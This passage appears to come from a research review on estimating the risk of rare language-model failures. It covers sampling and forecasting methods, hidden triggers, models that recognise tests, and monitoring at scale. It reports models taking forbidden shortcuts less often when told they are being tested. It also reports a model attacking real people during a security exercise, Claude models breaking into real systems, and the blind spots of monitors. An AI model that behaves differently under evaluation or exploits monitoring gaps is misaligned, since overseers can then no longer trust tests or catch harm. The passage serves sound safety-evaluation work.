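The method's estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. But for the harmful requests, each reference estimate came from 10,000 replies. A one-in-10,000 failure occurs once on average in a sample of that size, so the comparison is weak evidence about much rarer failures. The method requires access to the weights. It can also underestimate the risk if the unsafe version seldom produces a kind of harm that the original model can produce.

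Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, even without any intent to attack, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor estimate of the risk in actual use. Raising the temperature doesn't reliably bring out rare failures. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, the failure rate of GPT-OSS 20B fell as the temperature rose, and those of three other models stayed roughly the same.

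### When only rare inputs cause the failure

If the model always gives the same reply to the same input, the auditor has to estimate how often a triggering input occurs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simplified version of this problem in models with one, two or four layers. They drew each input token independently from a known distribution, such as tokens from Python code, and asked how often the model would rank a particular token highest as its next output. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times to measure these probabilities, and chose output tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method had only 65,536 runs.

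Two methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that produced the target token and then correcting the estimate for that search. A third, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, split the model's internal activity on each input into two parts, treated the parts as independent, and recombined them across inputs, so n inputs gave n² combinations to check. All three methods did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the most accurate overall.

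Searching for a triggering input fails when no clue leads towards one. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is infeasible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy, because every hash is about equally likely. This is why they remain interested in methods that use a model's internals, even though those methods were less accurate in the experiments.

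The comparison also made the methods look more usable than they were. Many estimates were exactly zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that an auditor wouldn't have those probabilities. They propose a way to score estimates that handles zeros, and a new method that breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. If a tenth of samples pass a first threshold, a tenth of those pass a second, and so on through six thresholds, the final event has a probability of one in a million.

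Their method adjusts internal activity to move samples past each threshold. When underestimates and overestimates were weighted about equally, it did better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models, and about as well on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition could do better because it tended to overestimate. Overestimating may be preferable in a safety audit, but the auditor should decide this before comparing methods.

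These experiments concern single tokens from very small models. Wu and Hilton note that the failures people worry about usually involve long outputs or actions in the outside world, and that a developer could simply block a single dangerous token.

### Forecasting from small tests to large-scale use

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, take a different approach and extrapolate from the riskiest tests. For each request, they measure the probability p that the model produces the unwanted behaviour, even if it never does so in the sample. They convert this into a score,

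ψ = −log(−log p),

and fit a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of how rare each score is. Extending the line forecasts the highest score among many more requests.

On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose p is about 10⁻⁶ for the riskiest request in a hundred and 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest in a thousand. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase, so the forecast is about 0.2% for the riskiest request in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

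Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the highest probability. Over a wider range of settings, 72% were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

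Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence, because the researchers could calculate it without sampling. In a smaller experiment, they sampled replies and checked for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

Jones and colleagues assume that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that a forecast can fail even when this assumption holds, if a rare kind of request appears in use but not in the tests. They used real prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic, and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large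 error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

Chance alone probably doesn't explain all eleven results, because Schwarzer and Niekum calculate that random noise usually makes this forecast too high. More likely, the risk rises faster than a straight line among the most dangerous prompts, or the small sample is missing some kinds of dangerous prompt. A hidden trigger is an extreme case of this second problem. If every ordinary request has almost no chance of causing harm and one request in a million always causes it, the ten highest scores in a thousand ordinary requests contain no information about the trigger.

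Schwarzer and Niekum also trained models to make the forecast more accurate. This reduced the average squared error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a language model had to protect a password, and by a factor of 14 in a simulated maze with rare traps. Only someone who can train the model can use this method, and it gives no assurance about kinds of input missing from both training and tests.

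### Models that recognise tests

Signs of a test can change a model's behaviour. If a model behaves worse when nothing in its input suggests a test, the inputs that trigger the worse behaviour are rare in a test suite and common after release.

Suppose a model passed all 10,000 tests in a suite but wrote in 96% of them that it might be being tested. If the auditor counted only the other 400, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate would rise from 0.03% to 0.75%. Even that limit would be too low if the model had detected that some of the 400 were tests without writing so.

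A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't by itself show that it behaves differently. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal activity of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the automated audit transcripts, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. But cheema argues that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

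An auditor can measure how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by varying only the signs that it is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment in which a task tempted Claude Fable 5.2 to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The 34% may also not be the rate in real use, because Fable 5.2 may have recognised the test without the extra line.

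Bad behaviour in a test is still important evidence. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a security test in which Claude Mythos 5 attempted to attack real people outside the exercise. In replications, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such behaviour as evidence of a failure even if the model suspected a simulation. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a simulation is less informative, because the suspicion may explain it.

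Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly distinguishes widespread misbehaviour from misbehaviour that depends on context. It argues that unknown, severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely. For the context-dependent kind, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and it lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

### Evidence from the corpus, internals and real use

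Training data can contain many examples of a trigger that almost never appears in tests. Lamerton and Roger needed to rate only 100 random training conversations to find some of their planted examples, but these made up at least 3% of the data. If someone hid 500 documents in a corpus of a billion, an auditor would have to sample about six million documents at random for a 95% chance of seeing one. Searching the whole corpus would be more practical, but the auditor would need some idea of what to search for. A trigger that a model learned through trial and error in reinforcement learning may not appear in any document.

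With access to internals, Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but only for requests they already had. Their method didn't find new triggers. Srivastava proposes detecting triggers with a probe that reads the model's internal activity, and gives a sample size that doesn't depend on how rare triggers are in tests. Auditors shouldn't rely on this result, because its correction for the probe's errors is wrong in general. Suppose a probe is right on 90% of inputs with a trigger and 90% of those without. If triggers appear in 10% of requests and those requests are the only ones that cause harm, and always do, the true risk is 10%, but the formulas give about 1.2% even with unlimited data.

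The method also requires a sample of real requests, and an auditor who has one may not need a probe. If 10% of real requests contain the trigger, running the model on 29 of them gives a 95% chance of including it. The main advantage of monitoring after release is that the trigger appears at its rate in use, however rare it was in tests, but the failure may already have caused harm by the time it is found. Monitoring for rare failures also produces many false alarms. If a failure occurs once in a million requests and a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, there are about a thousand false alarms for every real failure.

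Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes very large-scale monitoring, mostly of records from tests and training rather than public use. A first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. It missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

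The scan found all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but four cases leave its recall uncertain. The 95% Wilson interval starts at about 51%. The people who designed the scan also knew about those incidents. The first stage looked for internet access, so it would have missed misconduct that showed no sign of it.

Monitors may also become less effective as models change. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let a monitor catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. They found that many of these properties were weakening in the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release model tests, some faster than they had expected.
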